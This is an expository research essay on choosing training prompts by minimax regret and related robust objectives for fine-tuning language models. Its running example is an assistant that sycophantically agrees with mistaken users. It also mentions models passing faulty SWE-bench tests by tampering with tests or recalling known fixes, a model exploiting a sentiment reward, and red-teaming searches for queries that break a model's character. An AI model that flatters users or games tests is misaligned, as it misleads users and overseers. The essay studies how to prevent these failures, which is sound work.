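With a verifiable reward, a program can use 1 as the maximum instead of searching for a good answer. The estimated regret is then 1 minus the share of sampled answers that pass the check. If all 16 answers to a mistaken user fail, the estimate is 1, close to the true regret of 0.999. Moonshot AI used a similar rule to train its language model Kimi k1.5. According to Foster and colleagues, the company sampled questions in proportion to their failure rate.

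This works only if every prompt has an answer that can pass. Rutherford and colleagues tried the same formula on robot navigation. It performed about as well as learnability when they included only solvable levels, but badly when they allowed impossible ones, because those always rank highest. A single impossible prompt also breaks the minimax objective, because that prompt's estimated regret is 1 whatever the model does. The highest estimated regret is then the same for an assistant that corrects mistaken users as for one that agrees with them.

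If a developer assumes a fixed maximum for a reward model's scores, ranking prompts by that maximum minus the language model's average score also just ranks them from lowest average score to highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest reward can still allow goal misgeneralisation when even the best possible reward is low in some situations.

Even a correct estimate of regret only helps choose which prompts to train on. The model must still produce a good answer before reinforcement learning can reinforce it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from a mistaken user, and the assistant corrects such users once in 1,000 answers. Ordinary training would sample about a million answers before the first correction, while an adversary that chose only prompts from mistaken users would need about 1,000. But if the assistant corrected them only once in a million answers, even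 the adversary would need about a million.

An expert's answer can remove this delay as well as reveal the regret, because developers can train the model to imitate it.

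## When a high regret estimate is a false alarm

A regret estimate can also be too high. The adversary then keeps choosing a prompt on which the model has nothing useful to learn. This wastes training and can also reward the model for something undesirable. Some remedies for underestimates, such as taking more samples, make overestimates worse.

### Noise looks like regret

Suppose an assistant writes 16 limericks for a user, all equally good and impossible to improve. Its true regret is zero. But the reward model's scores contain errors, perhaps because it scores some rhymes higher than others for no good reason. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the average by about 1.77σ in expectation. With σ = 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.35. That is seven times the estimate of 0.05 for the assistant whose 16 answers all agreed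 with a mistaken user, even though that assistant's true regret was 0.85.

Larger samples increase the error. With 160 answers, the expected gap between the best score and the average grows to about 2.7σ. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of six scores, which eva uses, is about 2.5σ. If a method keeps the best score on record, a score that was high by chance stays there until a higher one replaces it.

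Randomness in the task has the same effect. If a game gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the player does, the best recorded reward soon reaches 1 while the average stays at 0.5, so the estimated regret remains 0.5 indefinitely. *TRACED* (2025) gives the formula for positive value loss, which ignores results worse than the critic predicted. If the critic's errors are pure noise with standard deviation s, this estimate is therefore about 0.4s instead of zero.

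A second reward model with independent errors would help avoid such false alarms. The program could pick the best answer by the first model's scores, then use the second model's scores to measure how far that answer exceeds the average. For the limericks, this estimate is zero in expectation. Scoring the same text again with the first model doesn't help if it always gives that text the same score.

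When the answers do differ in quality, the second model's estimate tends to be too low. Let the true quality of the answers have standard deviation τ. The ordinary estimate is about 1.77 · √(τ² + σ²), the truly best of the 16 answers exceeds the average by about 1.77τ, and the estimate from the second model is about

1.77 · τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 0.1, these are 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13. The method also fails if both reward models learned from the same comparisons and make the same mistakes.

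### Two users, one prompt

Some regret is real, but no model could remove it. Suppose a British user and an American user both type "How many ml in a pint?" The British user wants 568 and the American wants 473. The model earns a reward of 1 for giving the number the user wants and 0 for giving the other.

If the assistant replies with a single number, and says 568 with probability p, its regret is 1 − p with the British user and p with the American. These add up to 1, so the higher one is at least 0.5. The same holds whenever no answer can earn more than 1 in total from the two users. An answer that gives both numbers can earn more than that. If each user valued it at 0.9, the highest regret would fall to 0.1.

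When the proportions of users are known, average regret also has a floor. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), the unavoidable regret in a choice between two options is the smaller of two averages: the average gain from choosing the first option, counting only the cases where it is better, and the same average for the second. This floor is above zero exactly when either option might be better.

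If 90% of the users are British, the two averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so the floor is 0.1, which an assistant reaches by always saying 568. Minimax regret ignores the proportions and favours an even split between the two numbers, which raises the average regret to 0.5. Ordinary training on average reward would do better here.

This false alarm arises when the score depends on information the assistant doesn't have, such as the user's own rating, a simulated user's private goal or a reference answer that assumes one country. An ordinary reward model would not cause it, because its score depends only on the prompt and the answer. If most raters preferred 568, the model would score 568 higher for everyone, and an assistant that said 568 would have no estimated regret, even with an American user.

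For a single prompt, developers can avoid a false alarm by averaging each answer's scores over everyone who sends the prompt before they look for the best answer. This requires users to be represented in realistic proportions, which an adversary that picks users one at a time will distort.

### How training stalls

An adversary that finds such a prompt may keep choosing it forever. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a T-maze in which an agent must turn left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The best average reward an agent can guarantee in both versions of the maze is 0, which leaves a regret of 1 in each.

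The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth 0.9. An agent that solves none of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, using both versions equally often. The agent has achieved minimax regret but may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze.

The assistant's highest regret can't fall below 0.5 because of the question about pints. Agreeing with a mistaken user has a regret of 0.85, so an assistant that agrees with 59% of mistaken users has an average regret of 0.5 on their prompts. Training against the highest regret would reduce the rate of agreement to about 59%, but no further.

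Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. They compare the model with the best model that has the same information, and call the lowest average regret that any such model can achieve on a mixture its irreducible regret. If training ends within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret, then

deployment shortfall ≤ ε + (lowest achievable maximum regret − irreducible regret of the deployment mixture).

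Suppose the adversary can choose the question about pints, but after release all the users are mistaken about something else and every prompt they send has a clear best answer. With ε = 0.005, the bound is 0.005 + (0.5 − 0), or 0.505, which is loose enough to allow the assistant that agrees with 59% of them. One ambiguous prompt that hardly anyone sends can therefore weaken the guarantee for everyone else. If users sent only the question about pints, and equal numbers of them were British and American, the term in brackets would be zero and the bound would be 0.005.

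### Moving on from regret that no model can remove

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which a developer reaches in rounds:

1. Train against the highest regret in the usual way, until neither the agent nor the adversary can do better.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it could meet on the levels that the adversary has used, and remove those levels from the adversary's choices.
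3. Train again on the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that it can tell apart from the fixed ones.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

A new round can't raise the highest regret on the remaining levels, because the agent can always behave as before. It also can't change the regret on earlier levels, so the final agent still has the lowest achievable maximum regret. The first round would settle the assistant's answer about pints, and the next could address mistaken users.

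A simpler idea is to recalculate regret at each point in an episode, over all the levels that are still possible. Beukman and colleagues argue against this with a betting game. The agent gets a clue about which of two levels it is in, which is right 99% of the time, and then bets $100 on one of them. An agent that follows the clue wins $98 on average, $2 less than one that always bets correctly. But both levels remain possible after the clue, so an agent that minimised its highest regret from that point would bet at random. Similarly, an assistant trained this way would ignore a user's British spelling as evidence that they mean imperial pints.

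Their algorithm, ReMiDi (refining minimax regret distributions), approximates the rounds with several buffers of levels. It runs PLR⊥ on the first buffer for a fixed time, then starts another buffer, excluding any level the agent can't tell apart from earlier ones. In practice they ran a few rounds, for example four. The algorithm trains a single network throughout, updating it only on the parts of an episode that reveal a new kind of level.

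The ReMiDi experiments used exact regret, so bad estimates can't explain the results. In one game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary can hide the answer, which also makes the rewards ten times as large. The agent can then do no better than guess, which leaves a regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even an agent that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2.

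PLR⊥ therefore trained almost entirely on cases where the answer was hidden. In those cases, both methods found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, the same rate as guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi chose correctly every time, while PLR⊥ had in effect learned to guess there too.

ReMiDi also solved more ordinary mazes than PLR⊥ when the adversary could choose T-mazes or blindfold the agent. Even so, the PLR⊥ agent solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded, so a badly chosen set of levels doesn't always prevent learning. The difference between the two methods was large in simulated robots, where the robot had to walk in some levels and guess an arbitrary action in others. The table gives the average reward for walking over ten runs.

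| Robot | PLR⊥ | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain regret that no agent could remove. They report that stalling has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one agent can often do well on every level. Another reason is that current regret estimates are poor, and an adversary that can't identify the worst levels is less likely to get stuck on them. Better estimates would make stalling a more serious risk.

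ReMiDi also has to check whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. A program can do this easily for a single prompt by comparing the text, but it is much harder for a long conversation.

Choosing prompts by learnability is only a partial alternative. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proposes it on the grounds that irreducible regret no longer shows how much an agent can learn. It would work for the hidden lever, where a success rate of 1/64 gives a learnability of about 0.015. But if the assistant gives the right number of millilitres half the time, learnability is 0.25, the highest possible value, whether the assistant has half-learned the skill or is right by chance.

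### Faulty checks

A verifiable reward has a known maximum only if the check accepts correct answers, and even carefully prepared checks can reject them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix and a program runs tests on it. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were impossible, so OpenAI created this version from tasks that people had checked.

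In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, had tests that rejected working solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" after a separate review.

An adversary that ranked the tasks by 1 minus the model's success rate would choose much the same tasks as OpenAI chose for its audit. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of tasks drawn at random would have a faulty test, compared with 59% of the audited tasks, so the adversary would make faulty tests more than three times as common in training as random sampling would.

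Training on these tasks can waste time, and it can also give full reward to a solution that matches some arbitrary detail of the tests while giving none to a working solution that the tests reject. The model might find a matching solution by guessing, by tampering with the tests or by remembering the project's own fix. OpenAI also warned that models may have seen the tasks and their solutions in training.

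A faulty test and a settled proxy goal can give the adversary the same data. If the model fails all 16 attempts at a task, and fails again after more training, the test may be rejecting good answers or the model may never produce one. Dropping every prompt on which the model makes no progress would remove the prompts with mistaken users as well as those with faulty tests.

An answer from outside the model can sometimes show whether a high regret estimate is a false alarm. If an expert's correction of a mistaken user earns full reward, the prompt is solvable and the model's regret is real. For code, a reviewer would have to collect several independent solutions or read the tests, because one passing solution doesn't rule out a false alarm. SWE-bench takes its tests from each project's own fix, so that fix passes even when the tests reject other correct ones.

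Reviewing every prompt would be expensive, but developers could use the adversary's ranking to check the prompts with the highest estimated regret before training on them, then repair the faulty ones and keep the rest. In OpenAI's audit, more than half of the tasks reviewed were faulty. ReMiDi could also move on from a task with a faulty test, but only after training on it for a round, and it would then preserve whatever the model had learned from it.

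### Prompts no one would write

An adversary that writes its own prompts can drift towards ones unlike any a person would send. It might combine six contradictory instructions, or ask for a legal opinion in the form of a chess game. Raters have compared few answers to such prompts, so the reward model's scores on them are mostly unreliable. It also wouldn't matter much if the assistant handled these prompts badly.

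Searching for high regret makes this drift likely. Suppose the true regret is zero on every candidate prompt and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The largest error will average about 3.2σ among a thousand prompts and 4.9σ among a million. If the errors are larger on strange prompts, most of the prompts with the highest estimates will be strange. A more powerful adversary examines more prompts, so it will find larger errors as well as more real failures.

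Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations, rather than assuming the reward is reliable, and encourage safe behaviour there. For example, an assistant might ask what the user meant by a strange prompt for which there is no reliable reward.

Another option is to allow the adversary only plausible prompts. The minimax guarantee then covers only those. If a share ρ of the prompts after release fall outside the permitted set, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the average shortfall can be as high as

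(1 − ρ) · ε + ρ.

With ε = 0.005 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.015, which may be acceptable when strange prompts arrive by accident. But people trying to make a model misbehave write such prompts on purpose, and the average is a poor guide to how the model handles them.

The filter can also remove prompts that training needs. A simple way to judge a prompt's plausibility is to use the probability a language model assigns to it. A model trained on mostly accurate text will tend to assign a lower probability to a user saying that water boils at a higher temperature up a mountain than to a user saying the opposite. If one user in a thousand were mistaken, a filter that removed the least probable 1% of prompts could remove every mistaken user's prompt.

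A safer filter would keep any prompt that a person might sincerely send, however rarely. People could judge this for a sample of prompts, and a prompt based on a mistaken belief about boiling points would easily pass. Developers could also restrict the adversary to prompts from real users, which are at least plausible, but then the adversary couldn't create situations that no user had brought up.

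### Large regret and small harm

Even an accurate regret estimate can direct training towards something unimportant, because reward-model scores don't measure harm. Regret is a difference between scores, so the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry scores cancels out, but their scale still depends on how much raters agree.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer a recipe with a numbered list to one without. The formula gives a score gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. On another prompt, one answer gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, but only 70% of raters notice and prefer the safe answer, so the gap is about 0.85 points. An adversary would train the assistant on recipes first because the gap there is larger. If all the raters agreed about the recipe, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only the limits of training would keep the score finite.

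Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 on every prompt doesn't solve this, because the worst recipe would then count as much as the worst dose. Average reward also combines scores that aren't comparable across prompts, but it gives each of the N prompts a weight of only 1/N. An adversary can concentrate training on the prompt with the highest estimated regret, so its choices depend much more on the scores being comparable.

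Even with comparable units, regret would not distinguish harmful answers from merely suboptimal ones. Marklund and colleagues raise this objection to studies that measure performance against the best possible, and they name the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues as an example.

Suppose one user asks for comments on a poem. The best reply would be worth 1, the assistant's is worth 0.6, and having no assistant would be worth 0.4. Another user asks about a drug dose. The best reply would be worth 0.9 and the assistant's is worth 0.6, but without the assistant the user would have asked a pharmacist, which would be worth 0.8. Regret is 0.4 for the poem and 0.3 for the dose, so the adversary chooses the poem. Yet compared with having no assistant, the first user is better off by 0.2 and the second is worse off by 0.2.

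Marklund and colleagues also want to measure how serious a harm is, which requires a second reference point. They reject the worst possible outcome, because that is what a malicious system would bring about, and the usual worry is a system that causes damage while pursuing something else. They use the "orthogonal value" instead, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, this might be a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to stand. Write V∅ for the value without the system and V⊥ for the orthogonal value. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

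V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅.

When V∅ is above V⊥, η is the proportion of the difference between them that the system has destroyed, so it doesn't depend on the units of reward. In a small grid world where Marklund and colleagues calculate both, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is zero, so a system that achieves 5.85 has destroyed a quarter of the value.

The definition applies to a system's expected performance over a whole deployment, not to single answers, and the researchers don't propose it as a training objective. Using it to rank prompts would require estimating what each user would have done without the assistant. Raters could approximate this by comparing each answer with what the user would otherwise have done, as well as with other answers.

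For finding proxy goals, though, regret can be a better guide than harm. If the assistant praises a weak poem because it agrees with its users about everything, the praise is evidence of that habit even though it does no harm. Developers who ranked cases by harm would overlook it, and might not notice the habit until a user was wrong about a dose of medicine.

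## Other ways to give rare situations more weight

Regret is hard to estimate because it depends on the best reward a prompt allows. Several other methods also give rare failures more weight than averaging does, but they don't require knowing the best reward. If one of them reliably stopped an assistant from agreeing with mistaken users, developers would have little reason to estimate regret.

### The lowest reward

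The most direct alternative is to make the model's lowest reward as high as possible. With V(π; D) for the average reward of model π on a mixture D of situations, the objective is to find the π that maximises

min over D of V(π; D).

An adversary for this objective needs only the model's own rewards, which a program can measure by sampling answers.

However, suppose one question is so obscure that no answer to it can earn more than 0.1. No model's lowest reward can then exceed 0.1, so a model that earns 0.1 on that question is optimal under the lowest-reward objective even if it also earns only 0.1 on another prompt that allows 1.0. Its regret is zero on the first prompt but 0.9 on the second, so it would not be optimal under minimax regret. The assistant that earns 0.1 by agreeing with mistaken users is optimal under the lowest-reward objective for the same reason.

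Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. The best reward achievable on the worst level sets a floor. At least one optimal model earns the smallest achievable reward at or above this floor on every level the adversary does not choose. If a reward of 0.1 is possible on every level, that model can average 0.1 in deployment. This failure is possible even with exact optimisation, whereas the averaging theorem required training to stop short of the optimum.

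They also tried the objective in the mazes, by having PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL search for levels with low reward instead of high regret. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The researchers suspect the agents failed mainly because they hardly ever earned a reward to learn from.

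Maximising the lowest reward is also a problem with reward models, because their scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. This can determine which prompt has the lowest reward, but it does not affect regret. Maximising the lowest reward is sound when every situation allows the same maximum reward, such as when every problem is solvable and is scored 0 or 1, but it is then equivalent to minimax regret.

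### The worst share of answers

Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average reward over the worst share k of outcomes:

E[R | R ≤ q]

where R is the reward and q is the value that a share k of rewards don't exceed. Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary average, and a very small k approaches the lowest reward.

Suppose the agreeing assistant earns 0.95 with correct users and 0.1 with the one user in a thousand who is mistaken. Its average reward is 0.94915. With k = 0.01, only the worst 1% of outcomes count. Mistaken users make up a tenth of these, so the average over the worst 1% is 0.865. Agreeing with mistaken users therefore lowers the score by 0.085, compared with 0.00085 under the ordinary average. The clumsy assistant, which earns 0.94 on every prompt, has a lower average reward but scores higher on this measure for any k below 0.085.

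A developer has to choose k but doesn't need to know the proxy. The method is again weak when some prompts allow only a low reward. If 1% of prompts are so obscure that no answer can earn more than 0.05, they make up the entire worst 1%, and the model isn't penalised for agreeing with mistaken users.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to RLHF. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. Training began with every answer in each batch, so that the model could learn from its successes, and gradually narrowed to the answers with the lowest rewards. An assistant that rarely corrects mistaken users would also need full batches early on, since its few corrections would earn high rewards and be excluded as training narrowed.

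On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. These are averages over three training runs that varied considerably. The model also became slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews. After an opening that called a film awful and its plot stupid, it wrote that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this well even though it contradicts the rest of the review. Concentrating on the worst outcomes can therefore also increase the pressure to exploit a faulty reward.

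Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, an even smaller model, with the same method at several values of k. The table compares results for two of these values, using the probability of positive sentiment for reviews and a harmlessness score for the safety task. Higher is better on both measures.

| Training value of k | Reviews: worst 20% | Reviews: worst 80% | Safety: worst 20% | Safety: worst 80% |
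|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

For reviews, better results on the worst answers came with a lower overall average, though scores varied so much between runs that this trade-off is uncertain. In the safety task, the model that trained on the worst tenth did better on both measures.

Liu and colleagues then built a single model that takes k as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it should be. It performed nearly as well as the models trained separately for each k. But their objective takes the worst share of answers within each prompt and then averages over prompts, so every prompt still has a weight of 1/N. An assistant that always agrees gives a mistaken user only answers worth 0.1, so its worst answers to that user are no worse than its average ones, and the objective is still 0.94915. This version can discourage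 rare bad answers to common prompts, such as an occasional made-up citation, but it doesn't give rare prompts any more weight.

Chaudhary and colleagues rank answers from different prompts together and train on only the worst fraction, k, which can give rare prompts more weight. If the answers to mistaken users always fall in that fraction, their share of training grows by a factor of 1/k. Ordinary training needed a share of roughly 10% in two of the three mazes. Reaching 10% from 0.1% would mean discarding 99 of every 100 sampled answers.

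### The worst-served group

A developer who can sort the training data into groups can train against the highest average loss in any group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with the algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt, but is unrelated.) With L_g(π) for model π's average loss on group g, they look for the π that minimises

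max over g of L_g(π).

At each step, the program samples a comparison and raises the weight of its group, by more when the loss is higher. It adjusts this increase so that small groups don't end up with less weight merely because they are sampled less often. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and trains the model on that comparison using its group's new weight.

If the comparisons with mistaken users formed their own group, a reward model that got those preferences backwards would have a highest group loss of 2.08, and training would concentrate on that group.

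But someone has to label the mistaken users first, and a developer who thinks of doing that already suspects the proxy. Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's label to the prompt, so an assistant trained this way might correct users only when the prompt labels them as mistaken, which real prompts never do. The method is better suited to groups a developer can identify in advance, such as people from different countries. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on opinion data from different groups around the world, and report that performance improved for the worst-served groups and differences between groups shrank. They caution that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

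Using the highest loss has the same flaw as using the lowest reward, because some of the loss may be unavoidable. Suppose another group consists of limericks on which raters split 55 to 45. No model can get its loss on them below about 0.69. On mistaken users, where raters choose the correction 90% of the time, a model reaches the same loss by treating correction and agreement as equally likely. Training against the highest loss would therefore do little to improve the model beyond a coin toss on mistaken users, although the best possible loss there is 0.33. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but, like regret, it requires an estimate of the best possible result.

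Ramesh and colleagues also show that when reward is maximised under a KL penalty, the exact optimum for the worst group is the same as the ordinary optimum. Giving a group extra weight therefore helps only when training stops short of the optimum or the model can't fit every group at once. Averaging can also leave a proxy in place in these two cases.

### The worst nearby mixture of prompts

Training can also prepare for changes in the mix of prompts without any group labels. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train against the worst mixture within a chosen distance of the training data. They mainly use total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one mixture into another. For a permitted distance v, the language model maximises

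min over D within distance v of the training mixture of V(π; D)

where V here includes the KL penalty. They train the reward model in a similar way, against the mixture of comparisons on which its loss is highest.

In practice, the program changes the weights within each batch. With 100 prompts in a batch and v = 0.1, it can raise the weight of the prompt with the lowest reward from 1% to 11% by taking weight from prompts with high rewards. Judging by the mazes, that could be enough to correct the agreeing assistant, but only when the batch includes a mistaken user. If one user in a thousand is mistaken, about 90% of batches include none.

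The developer has to decide how much change to prepare for. If the share of mistaken users rises from 0.1% in training to 50% after release and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.499. Setting v that high lets the adversary put about half the weight on the single lowest-reward prompt. The objective is then close to maximising the lowest reward, and most of the extra weight may go to an obscure question that no model can answer well.

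Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of preference data and tested them on two others. They report that their method made reward models more accurate on average, with a marked gain on reasoning, and that the robust methods for training language models also did better on the unfamiliar data. These tests don't distinguish a model that pursues a known proxy from one that pursues the intended goal. The proofs that the method converges also assume much simpler models than those in the experiments.

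Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use "robust" in a different sense in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. Their method is for cases where the Bradley–Terry model misdescribes people's choices. For example, someone might prefer answer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. The researchers first train a more flexible model of preferences, then use it to reduce the random error in the main model's estimates. On a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge preferred their model's answers to those of nine other methods between 53% and 98% of the time. The method could make the reward more accurate, but it doesn't give rare prompts more weight.

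### Adding the failures to the training data

All the methods so far reweight prompts the developer already has. A developer can instead look for prompts on which the model fails and add them to the training data, which raises the share of distinguishing prompts. The developer can then keep training on average reward as before.

Developers needn't add much data. In a collection of 31,000 prompts, 31 of them from mistaken users, adding about 280 more prompts from mistaken users would raise their share to 1%, and adding about 3,400 would raise it to 10%. In the mazes, ordinary training needed a share somewhere in this range. Thresholds for language models may differ, so a developer would have to check whether the new data worked. Adding too many of these prompts could also create a new proxy, because an assistant that mostly meets mistaken users can earn high rewards by contradicting everyone.

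AI systems can now do much of this work for failures that people have already identified. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small language models. One was sycophancy, defined in the study as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth, which is much like what the agreeing assistant does.

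Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and data, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model produce answers that didn't give in to the user, then trained it on those answers.

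An attempt's improvement on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements. If an attempt closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the arithmetic mean would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by improving on the others.

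For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in automated conversations designed to provoke them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy attempts. Sycophancy was harder to reduce, and the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap in runs that tested its parts.

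In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples covering all ten failures, the model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A small amount of well-chosen data can therefore have a large effect, though the audit covered only those ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

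People had to know about the failures first. The researchers chose all ten, and each agent's instructions described the behaviour to correct and named the benchmarks. The benchmarks also had to be varied, because improving the score on just one did not produce a method that generalised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to improve against for unknown or rare failures without benchmarks. They suggest training a model to predict a new system's failures from those of its predecessors.

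In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe another agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy with little human help. A developer who doesn't know which failures to correct has to search more widely. Anthropic describes one method, abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of user queries that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. This search needs a description of good behaviour instead of a list of failures, much as eva needs a reward model to find prompts with high estimated regret.

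A broad search can still miss a proxy if the judge's scores favour the same proxy. If the judge scores agreeable answers higher, it will count replies that agree with mistaken users as successes, and those prompts will never enter the training data.
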